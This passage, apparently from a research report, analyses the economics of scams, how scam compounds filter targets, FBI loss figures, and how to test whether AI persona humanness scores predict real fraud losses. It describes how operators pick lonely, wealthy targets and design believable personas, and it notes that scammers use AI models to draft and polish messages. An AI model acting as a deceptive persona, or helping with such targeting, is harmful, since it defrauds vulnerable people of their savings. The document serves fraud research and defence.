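In Herley's model, a share *d* of the population is "viable", meaning that an attack on them brings a net gain *G*. An attack on anyone else wastes a cost *C*, such as the hours a fraudster spends writing to them. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the gains exceed the wasted costs, so that *dG* > (1 − *d*)*C*, or:

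d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, approaching everyone is profitable only if the gain from each viable target is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Otherwise, a fraudster has to choose whom to approach, using whatever signs suggest that someone will pay. People who will pay and people who won't can show the same signs, so the fraudster needs a cut-off, as a judge in a Turing test does.

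Herley gives an example in which the gain is nine times the cost and the signs rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the fraudster using the best cut-off attacks 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others, so about 8.2% of the population become victims. If only 1% is viable, the best cut-off is much stricter and the fraudster attacks only about a third of the viable people, so victims make up roughly 0.34% of the population. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

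A cheap way of telling who is viable is therefore valuable. Emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply begins a conversation that takes up the fraudster's time. A far-fetched story makes sceptical readers remove themselves before that cost arises. Suppose that a fraudster sends two emails to equally large groups, and that each payer loses $1,000:

| | Plausible email | Far-fetched email |
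|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| Payers | 10 | 8 |
| Money taken | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | −$10,000 | $7,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $0.10 | $9,900 | $7,995 |

If each conversation costs $20, the far-fetched email that almost everybody sees through makes a profit, while the more convincing one makes a loss. The far-fetched email can also lead to more victims. A gang with time for 1,000 conversations could send it to 20 times as many people as the convincing one and expect 160 people to pay instead of 10.

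At 10 cents per conversation, the plausible email is more profitable. Herley likewise argues that when an attack costs nothing, as with spam, the attacker has little reason to leave anyone out. AI personas make conversations cheaper, so they could give attackers less reason to drive sceptics away and make a convincing disguise more valuable than it was in 2012. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that forced labour was still cheaper than access to AI models, though the price of access was falling.

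Herley's argument is a model rather than a finding about actual profits. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he gives no data on which emails succeed. Most Nigerian-prince emails might come from beginners who copy a familiar format and rarely make money, while the few emails that are more plausible do better. Counting the emails in circulation can't show which kind makes more money.

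### How scam compounds choose their targets

Gressel and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence through interviews with 145 industry insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were people in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

They described filtering targets from the first few messages. One trafficking survivor had to find out each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decided whether to continue. Operators looked for people with money who seemed lonely, responsive and not very sceptical. They dropped those who had little money, replied rarely, formed no emotional bond or kept expressing doubts.

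The compounds filter people, as in Herley's model, but they do it through conversation and don't seem to rely on absurd stories. Their first messages look ordinary, such as a text to a "wrong number". Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry. The compound had chosen that job because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and because it made the persona look too well off to be after their money. The second reason concerns the persona's apparent motive, which a humanness test doesn't measure.

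The compound's rules required workers to hand a target over to senior staff once they had won the target's trust. All 145 accounts described specialists taking over when it was time to extract large sums, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. A persona can therefore contribute to a large loss without asking for money. In an operation like this, its usefulness depends on how many trusting people with savings it passes on. A persona that also wins over people with no savings could score higher on trust but be worth less to the compound.

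The interviews show that filtering is normal practice, but they don't show how much it adds to profits. The researchers took notes instead of recording the conversations, for safety reasons, and had no payment records to compare the targets the compounds kept with those they dropped. Still, if operators abandon people with persistent doubts, a high detection rate among first contacts may mean that the filter is working.

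### Who loses the money

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. The losses were very unevenly distributed between types of crime.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |
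| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints but 41% of losses. Reported losses had risen 32% since 2024 for investment fraud and 38% for romance fraud. Phishing was the most common complaint, but its average loss was about a hundredth of that for investment fraud. A test that counts clicks on a phishing link therefore imitates a very common attack, but not the kind that causes the largest losses.

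Losses also differ greatly by age. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, complainants in their twenties reported losing an average of about $25,400, and those aged 60 or over about $202,000. People aged 60 or over filed 44% of the romance fraud complaints and reported 63% of the losses. Older people usually have more savings to lose, so their larger losses don't prove that they are easier to deceive. But experiments on students leave out the age group that reports the largest losses.

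Within an age group, a few people lose far more than the rest. Of the 201,266 complainants aged 60 or over, 12,444 (6%) lost more than $100,000 each. This makes the average amount in the loss formula hard to estimate from a small study. If 99 victims lose $1,000 each and one loses $500,000, the average is $5,990, but the estimate from a study that misses the one with the large loss will be $1,000.

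### What reported losses leave out

The FBI's figures cover only people who complained, so they leave out victims who didn't report because they were ashamed or still believed in the investment. The 78% of Operation Level Up's contacts who were unaware of the fraud had no reason to report it before the FBI called. Some losses may also be counted more than once. According to the report, losses listed under recovery scams, in which fraudsters offer to get stolen money back, may include the money lost in the original scam.

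Romance and investment fraud also overlap. A victim who meets a supposed partner online and then invests in a fake platform could fit either category. About 42% of the losses listed under romance and confidence fraud involved cryptocurrency. That category also includes scams by callers who pretend to be a relative in trouble, so it doesn't measure romance scams alone.

A more basic problem for evaluating personas is that complaints don't record how many people a fraudster contacted, how many replied or how many became suspicious. Complaints can help estimate the average amount lost, which is the last factor in the loss formula, but not the other four factors.

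Another problem with the report's AI figures is that they depend on whether the victim noticed the AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and losses of $893 million. Only 626 of these concerned romance and confidence fraud, or 2.7% of all complaints of that type. Losses to an AI persona that nobody recognised would be missing from these figures, so the figures understate the harm from AI more as personas become more convincing.

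The FBI recorded $632 million in AI-related investment losses, compared with over $8 billion in all investment losses. It argues that this gap shows many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because many of those frauds may not have used AI. The compound interviews are better evidence of undercounting. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT in their daily work. Much of this use was human scammers translating and polishing their messages, which a victim would be unlikely to notice.

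### Detection that prevents nothing

Ho and colleagues use the term *consequential validity* for whether successful detection helps to prevent deception. They distinguish it from *external validity*, which is whether a detector that works on test recordings also works on real calls. A detector could work on real calls without helping to prevent deception, for example if the decision margin was negative.

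They propose measuring an *attack prevention rate*, the share of attempted deceptions in which the target doesn't complete the harmful action. Identifying an attack after the target has paid doesn't count. Because software that blocked every call would score perfectly on this measure, they would report it together with the *benign pass-through rate*, the share of legitimate conversations that go ahead without unnecessary interruption.

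Most frauds fail without any help, so a prevention rate also needs a comparison group that has no protection. Suppose 2% of unprotected targets pay a persona and 1% pay when software warns them. The prevention rate is 99% with the software and 98% without it. Ho and colleagues would credit the software with the difference of one percentage point, which is half of the payments that would be made without it.

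Studies of efforts to make targets more suspicious also need a comparison group. A training course could raise the detection rate from 10% to 60% and still prevent no losses, if everyone it made suspicious would have refused to pay anyway. Another course could raise detection by only two percentage points and prevent most of the losses, if the few people it alerted were the ones about to send their savings.

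Operation Level Up shows why the comparison group matters. The FBI estimates that its warnings in 2025 saved victims $226 million, or about $60,000 per person notified. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much more they would have lost without a warning. Some might have run out of money or become suspicious on their own. If the FBI had more names than it could contact at once, it could call people in random order and compare the losses of those it had reached with those of people still waiting.

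Ho and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, with no data showing that it prevents more fraud. They recommend testing four conditions: no automated defence, software that examines only the voice or video, software that examines only the conversation, and software that examines both. They count a prevented loss of $10 the same as one of $100,000, so measuring financial harm would also require recording the amounts.

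### How to test whether a score predicts losses

*Predictive validity* is how well a test measure forecasts the outcome that matters outside the test. None of the experiments described so far connects a persona's humanness score with money people lost outside the experiment. The FBI has figures for losses but no matching humanness scores.

A correlation within one study can seem to fill this gap. People who found ViKing's callers more credible were more likely to disclose the secret, for instance. But that compares individuals who talked to the same system. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is more dangerous needs a comparison between models, and the relationship can run the other way there. These numbers are invented:

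| | Persona C | Persona D |
|---|---|---|
| Targets who believe it is human | 80% | 40% |
| Believers who comply | 10% | 30% |
| Doubters who comply | 2% | 10% |
| All targets who comply | 8.4% | 18% |

With either persona, people who believe it is human are at least three times as likely to comply. D convinces half as many people as C but gets more than twice as much compliance, perhaps because it has a better story or asks more persistently. A study of C alone, however large, would show that belief and compliance are correlated, but not that D is more dangerous.

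Similarly, Zhan and colleagues found that people trusted the direct version of their chatbot less than the reciprocal one but gave the direct version more data. Trust and disclosure therefore ranked the two versions in opposite orders. This is weak evidence about personas in general, because the study compared only three malicious versions and its count of disclosed data included false answers.

A study of predictive validity would therefore use the persona rather than the person as the unit of analysis. Researchers would give each persona a humanness score from judges, a detection rate and a compliance rate for a harmless request. They would then randomly assign other people to the personas and measure the losses per person contacted. The effective sample size would depend mainly on the number of personas. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between score and loss would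 require about 29 personas, and a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85. With only six systems, as in Jones and Bergen's side-by-side test, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9.

Each persona would also need many targets. If about 1% of people pay, 1,000 contacts yield only about ten payers, so a study of 29 personas could involve 29,000 people and still measure each persona's payment rate only roughly. The personas should differ widely in how human they seem, because if they all score near the maximum, their ranking will be mostly due to chance.

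Researchers could avoid risking participants' savings by giving them a sum large enough to matter, letting a persona try to obtain it, and afterwards returning whatever the persona took. This would be closer to a real loss than installing an app, but people may be more careless with money they have just received than with their savings.

Records of actual frauds would avoid that problem. When police seize a compound's computers, they may find conversations, contact lists and payment records. Judges could read the early part of each conversation, without knowing how it ended, and rate how human and how trustworthy the scammer seemed. Researchers could then check whether those ratings predicted losses better than simpler facts, such as the target's age or the size of the first request. The records would have to include people who never replied or never paid, because researchers can't learn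 what makes a persona successful from victims alone. Compounds also choose which targets to pursue, so a persona might appear to cause large losses only because managers used it on richer people.

Complaint forms could supply some of the same information at much lower cost. Ho and colleagues ask that incident reports record what the fraudster requested, when the target made the decision and whether anyone intervened. If the forms also asked when victims first had doubts, and about what, they would show how often people became suspicious before paying but paid anyway.
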